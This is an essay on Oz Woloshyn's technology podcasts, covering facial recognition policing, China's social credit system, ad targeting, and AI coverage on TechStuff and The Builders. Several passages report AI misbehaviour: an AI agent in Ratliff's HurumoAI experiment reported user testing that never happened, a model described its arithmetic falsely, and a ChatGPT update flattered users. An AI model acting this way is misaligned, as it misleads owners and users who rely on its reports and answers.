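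The following month the police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote that detectives had requested 7,024 facial recognition searches in 2018, which led to 998 arrests. Both statements can be true if "on the basis of" means "solely on the basis of", but few listeners would have understood it that way.

On the day the episode came out, Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law published *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a report on the photographs that police feed into facial recognition programs. In 2017, New York detectives searched with a poor image of a man who had stolen beer and found no useful match. One of them thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a picture of Harrelson and arrested one of the men the program returned. Singleton's audit records would show that this search took place but not that it was a bad idea. The NYPD published a facial recognition policy in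 March 2020, and a city law passed that year required the department to disclose more about its surveillance tools.

The case of Trevis Williams shows how little the promised further investigation can add. In April 2025 New York police arrested him for indecent exposure after the program offered his photograph as a possible match and the victim picked him out of a set of pictures. Williams was about eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone data placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that July. The police had more than a computer match, as their rules required, but the victim's choice was not independent evidence because the program had selected Williams for his resemblance to the suspect. Danzig had the same worry about officers who approve a strike using information that machines have already filtered.

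The host who narrated the visit found Singleton reassuring but thought the system could still be abused. That was a reasonable conclusion from an interview with an official, but a little too narrow, because what happened to Williams can be explained without any abuse.

Mary Haskett, a co-founder of the facial recognition company Blink Identity, gave the hosts a better answer than the department did. She thought it unrealistic to ask the police to give up such a useful tool voluntarily, and wanted legislators to set the limits. She objected to the use of the technology without consent. A rule requiring consent would suit her company, which hoped to let concertgoers use their faces as tickets, but she is right that the police should not set their own rules.

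### China's "social credit score"

Haskett was less reliable on China. She and her co-founder, Alex Kilpatrick, described a single score for how good a citizen someone is. They said a person's score might drop if cameras caught them jaywalking or spending too many late nights at a bar, and that someone with a low score could not buy a plane ticket or live in certain areas. The hosts added that online browsing, purchases and friends with low scores could count against someone.

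Scholars who have read the Chinese regulations describe something much more fragmented. Neither Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School nor Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Berlin research institute MERICS, found a national score for individuals. Chinese courts do keep a blacklist of people who fail to obey judgments, usually by not paying a debt, and people on it cannot buy plane tickets. Some towns, such as Rongcheng, experimented with points for good and bad conduct. Sesame Credit, a private scoring scheme run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, used data about shopping and social connections. The guests had mistakenly described these separate programs as a single system.

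The hosts' account of the repression of Uyghurs, which did not require a citizen score, holds up better. They said that Uyghurs in the city of Kashgar had to register to enter a mosque, where they faced a bank of cameras, and that people had stopped going. Two weeks before the episode, Human Rights Watch had published its analysis of an app that police used in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. The system behind the app singled out people for conduct as ordinary as using too much electricity, and officials sent some of them to detention camps.

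Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, claimed that Russian computer scientists had helped the Syrian government find dissidents through social media and text messages, and that within six months no moderate opposition was left. His account leaves out years of siege and bombing, so listeners cannot tell from it how much the surveillance mattered, though it may well have helped the government arrest people.

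Kai-Fu Lee argued that China's AI would perform better because its companies had more data from people using their phones to order food, rent bicycles and pay for things. He thought Chinese users were more pragmatic and asked fewer questions about an app that offered them something useful. His example was a lending app, backed by his own fund, that takes data from a customer's phone before deciding on a loan. The hosts told listeners that the fund had also invested in Megvii, a facial recognition company. Lee knew the business well, but an investor's impression of his customers is weak evidence of what a whole population thinks about privacy.

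### An advertisement, a pair of glasses and a headset

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, had a stillborn baby in November 2018. Advertisements for baby products kept appearing on her phone, and she wrote an open letter to the technology companies. CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* quotes her point that the companies had noticed her pregnancy hashtags but apparently not her searches for "baby not moving". She wrote that when she marked the advertisements as irrelevant, the companies assumed she had given birth and showed her products for newborns.

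A Facebook executive replied that users could turn off advertisements about parenting. Brockell answered that she had never asked anyone to turn them on, Good Morning America reported. The case is good evidence that targeted advertising can be cruel without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because Brockell could see what the companies showed her but not how their programs had chosen it. More than 20,000 pregnancies a year end in stillbirth in the United States, so many other parents could have had the same experience, but her letter doesn't show how many did.

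Noè Socha, a guitarist with very limited sight, tried eSight glasses, which film the scene in front of the wearer and show an enlarged image on small screens close to the eyes. A single trial is more informative for these glasses than for most devices, because the wearer can immediately compare his sight with and without them, and anyone can check the result by asking him to read a sign. The trial does not show whether Socha would still wear them after a month, or whether they would help someone with a different eye condition.

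Woloshyn tried the Halo headset, which passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Its makers said this would help people learn movements faster, but he could not detect any effect. This doesn't show that the headset fails, because ordinary variation between practice sessions could easily hide a small improvement. Feeling quicker wouldn't have shown that it works either, since he knew the current was on.

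## Woloshyn's AI coverage since 2025 on TechStuff and at Kaleidoscope

Since January 2025 Woloshyn has hosted *TechStuff*, a podcast on which he discusses AI nearly every week. The episodes show which subjects he thinks are worth covering and whom he trusts to explain them. They add little evidence about AI itself, because the hosts of a news show mostly react to what other reporters have found. Woloshyn made no regular programme about AI between the end of *Sleepwalkers* and the start of 2025, so listeners did not hear his week-by-week reaction to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

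### The second season that never came

The hosts had planned a second season of *Sleepwalkers*. They discussed what they were looking forward to in it on iHeart Podcast Network's *CES x OMD Sleepwalkers Bonus Episode*, timed for the CES electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2020. They also replayed part of their conversation with Harari and challenged a start-up to invent a new flavour of seltzer using machine learning. iHeart made the episode for OMD, an agency that plans and buys advertising for large companies. OMD was an odd partner for a show that had told the story of Gillian Brockell and the baby advertisements, though the episode's title made the arrangement clear.

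No second season followed. In April 2025 the feed returned as *kill switch*, a new show hosted by the journalist Dexter Thomas, with the claim that much of what the first season had explored "is now reality". That is true, partly because some of it was already reality when the season aired. The parole board had denied Rodriguez parole almost three years before his story appeared on *Sleepwalkers*, and the New York police were already running thousands of facial recognition searches a year.

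*kill switch* is more practical than its predecessor. According to Radio Online's *Kaleidoscope, iHeartPodcasts Launch ''Kill Switch'' Podcast*, Thomas planned segments on protecting digital privacy and on running a language model at home, which offers a small privacy gain because users don't have to send their questions to a company. Thomas also promised to find out whether an algorithm can get a person arrested, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams the same month.

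Kate Osborn, an executive producer of the show, hoped it would help listeners "reclaim control of their lives". *Sleepwalkers* had a larger aim, to help people "stay in control of our future". Listeners can change their own privacy settings after an episode of *kill switch*, but to change how the police use facial recognition they would have to join with other people, as Harari had advised.

### A company built on curiosity and advertising

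Woloshyn founded Kaleidoscope in 2022 with Mangesh Hattikudur, an executive producer of *Sleepwalkers* who had run podcast development at iHeartMedia. iHeartMedia, their former employer, became Kaleidoscope's distributor. The companies announced the first shows in iHeartMedia's *iHeartPodcasts and Kaleidoscope Team Up to Launch a Packed Slate* (2022), five weeks before ChatGPT was released. None was about AI, and their subjects were rare Amazonian chocolate, astrology, a Greek bank robber and the murders of three radio hosts in Miami, which Woloshyn was to investigate himself.

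Tani (2025) reports in *Kaleidoscope looks to be the National Geographic of podcasting* that two hits, about Elon Musk and a Soviet cosmonaut, helped the company's founders decide to focus on science and the future. They had just raised $5 million, and they told Tani that advertisers were eager to appear beside serious work on these subjects. Woloshyn argued that podcast networks had replaced many kinds of cable channel and magazine, but that nobody in podcasting was telling stories like National Geographic. In February 2026 he told Semafor that the company's plans would "resonate with brands, partners, and audiences".

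This is not unusual, since advertising pays for a great deal of good journalism, but it gives the company a reason to make the future sound exciting. In May 2025 *TechStuff* ran an interview with a reporter about students using AI to cheat their way through college. Four days later the same feed carried an episode on how AI assistants can transform education, presented by the writer Malcolm Gladwell and paid for by IBM. It was labelled an advertisement in the notes, but a listener who let one episode run into the next could have missed that.

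### TechStuff changes hosts, twice

*TechStuff* began in 2008. Its longtime host, Jonathan Strickland, introduced Woloshyn and Preiss in his final episode, in January 2025, according to TechStuff. They settled into two episodes a week. On Fridays they went through the news and then asked a reporter to explain one story at greater length. On Wednesdays they usually ran a single interview of about half an hour. iHeartPodcasts' *TechStuff* listing for April to July 2025 credits Woloshyn with eight of these interviews and Preiss with two, and leaves a few uncredited.

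Kaleidoscope's description of *TechStuff* still named Preiss in February 2026, but by May the company had replaced her name with "the brightest minds covering tech" without giving a reason. It had also rewritten the questions the show promised to answer, changing "why AI feels human" to "whether AI will replace us".

The new arrangement suits a news programme. For one round-up in 2026, TechStuff brought in Reed Albergotti of Semafor on OpenAI, Taylor Lorenz on school safety software that ends up tracking students, and Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker on the history of movements against technology. All three knew their subjects better than a general host could. But a host with three experts can spend the hour asking questions, without giving the opinions that two hosts have to give when they discuss the news.

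### What Woloshyn has said, and what he has asked

iHeartPodcasts' episode notes mostly give a guest and a question. One of the few positions they attribute to Woloshyn himself comes from June 2025, when he discussed "the uncomfortable truth" that the people who build AI models often cannot explain how they work. This is the black box problem again, and he seems to think much the same about it as he did in 2019.

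Two months earlier, he and Preiss had covered research in which Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its own models. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal calculations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and combining them gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That is a reason to distrust a model's account of itself. If a parole board asked a chatbot to justify a risk score, the board might get a clear, sensible explanation unrelated to how the program reached the number.

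Companion chatbots were barely discussed in 2019, but *TechStuff* covered them repeatedly. In May 2025 alone, the hosts discussed Meta employees' worries about under-age users, a start-up that uses chatbots to help people get over being ghosted, and chatbot conversations that feed delusions. OpenAI had just withdrawn a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' ratings, which tend to be higher for answers people like.

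Later that year OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure how often a chatbot causes the illness. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone will affirm the beliefs of a very large number of people who are losing touch with reality.

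The most concrete episode on regulation was about the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The guest, Olivia Carville of Bloomberg, also hosts *Levittown*, a Bloomberg and Kaleidoscope series about faked pornographic pictures of young women from a New York suburb. On *Sleepwalkers*, the greater worry had been fake videos of politicians. Critics of the law think people will abuse the removal rule to take down lawful material, because platforms rushing to meet the deadline have little reason to check requests.

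By the time Woloshyn interviewed Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, the argument about China had shifted from data to computer chips. In 2019 Kai-Fu Lee had told the hosts that China would benefit from having more data. Sullivan talked about chips, where the Biden administration had tried to keep America's lead by subsidizing domestic factories and restricting exports to China. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while data is easy to copy, so a government can slow a rival more effectively by restricting chips.

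Woloshyn came to the fear of losing control of AI from an unusual direction. In April 2025 he interviewed the journalist Evan Ratliff about the Zizians, a small group that grew out of Californian circles preoccupied with the danger of AI, and some of whose members face murder charges. A crime story is a poor introduction to the idea, since it makes the worry itself look like a symptom. By the new year the show was asking about it directly. StationLM's *Get every episode of TechStuff analyzed* lists an episode of January 2, 2026, called *Will There Be An AI Catastrophe In 2026?*

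The year has almost ended without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about how likely one was, because someone who had put the chance at 5 percent would also have expected a quiet year. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, another of Woloshyn's guests, came on to explain how to interpret predictions about AI and why people should accept uncertainty. Forecasters can show that their probabilities are sound by making many predictions and checking whether the events they call 5 percent likely happen about one time in twenty, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

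### Working with agents

Woloshyn's interviews about AI and jobs have mostly been with people who tried the technology in their own lives. In 2026 Joanna Stern discussed on TechStuff her year of using AI for almost everything, from diagnosing her son's praying mantis to keeping a health log, and Woloshyn asked how she thought it would affect employment. Her experience is a good guide to what the tools are like to use, but the effect on jobs will depend on how many people employers decide they still need.

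Ratliff went further in the second season of *Shell Game*, which Kaleidoscope and iHeart began releasing in November 2025. He started a company, HurumoAI, and staffed it entirely with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own rather than just answering questions. The agents built an app and, according to Scientific American, got very good at LinkedIn posts. They also talked to each other without him. Ratliff wrote in Wired that one agent reported progress on user testing that had never taken place.

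The invented progress report is the most useful result of the experiment. An owner who employs agents to save time will want to read their reports rather than check their work, and so becomes as dependent on the machines as Danzig's president. Ratliff noticed the invention because he was making a show about the company. He ran it in 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so his results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but their owners will also have less reason to check for them.

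### The Builders

In October 2026 Kaleidoscope launched *The Builders*, a series of interviews by Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs and Elon Musk. In Podnews' *Walter Isaacson’s New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026), Woloshyn and Hattikudur say they are making podcasts for "an audience that doesn't want to watch the future" but wants "a stake in it".

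*TechStuff* now opens its description with the line "Behind every innovation is a new kind of power". This is a sharper starting point than the 2019 promise about staying in control of "our" future, because it raises the question of who has the power. The phrase "a stake" is vaguer, because it covers both citizens affected by a decision and shareholders in a company that profits from it, who can want opposite things.

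The guests announced for *The Builders* are entrepreneurs, scientists and technologists, whereas *Sleepwalkers* had also included Rodriguez and Brockell. Several of the new guests have business ties to one another. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp co-founded Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces. Garry Tan was an early employee there and designed its logo. Thiel's investment fund backed Anduril, Palmer Luckey's weapons company.

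Isaacson does ask them hard questions. TechStuff, which carries the series on its own feed, advertised an interview in which he asked Luckey who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone, and why Luckey believes robots make war less deadly. Luckey, who sells these weapons, has argued elsewhere that a weapon able to tell a school bus from a tank is better than a land mine that cannot. That comparison is correct, but a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each strike becomes more accurate.

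Tan told Isaacson he feared a future under five AI "kings". His firm, Y Combinator, invests in the start-ups that would have to compete with them, which gives him a financial interest but doesn't make him wrong. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that Musk, in his own interview, said he thought his cost-cutting campaign in Washington had proved that the government could not solve its deficit from within. AI and robots might help by making the economy grow much faster. But the United States raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on personal income and wages, so if robots replace workers, the government would have to tax somebody else, most obviously the owners of the robots, who include Musk.

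Isaacson has stated his own conclusions more openly than Woloshyn has. In the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), he describes innovators who fear that AI could doom humanity but feel trapped in a race none of them can pause. He worries that they are putting their talent into agents that leave humans out of the loop. Danzig said something similar about the leaders of 1914, and the same caution applies here. People who profit from a race have a reason to describe it as unstoppable, and a guest who says he is trapped has not explained what he would do if his rivals agreed to stop.

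A long interview gives a powerful guest plenty of time to make his case, and the interviewer cannot check each claim as it comes. *TechStuff* scheduled a discussion of the Karp and Luckey episodes for November 20, with journalists who had covered both men for years. This may be the best use of Woloshyn's position as host, because reporters who remember what Karp and Luckey promised five years ago can compare it with what the two men did.
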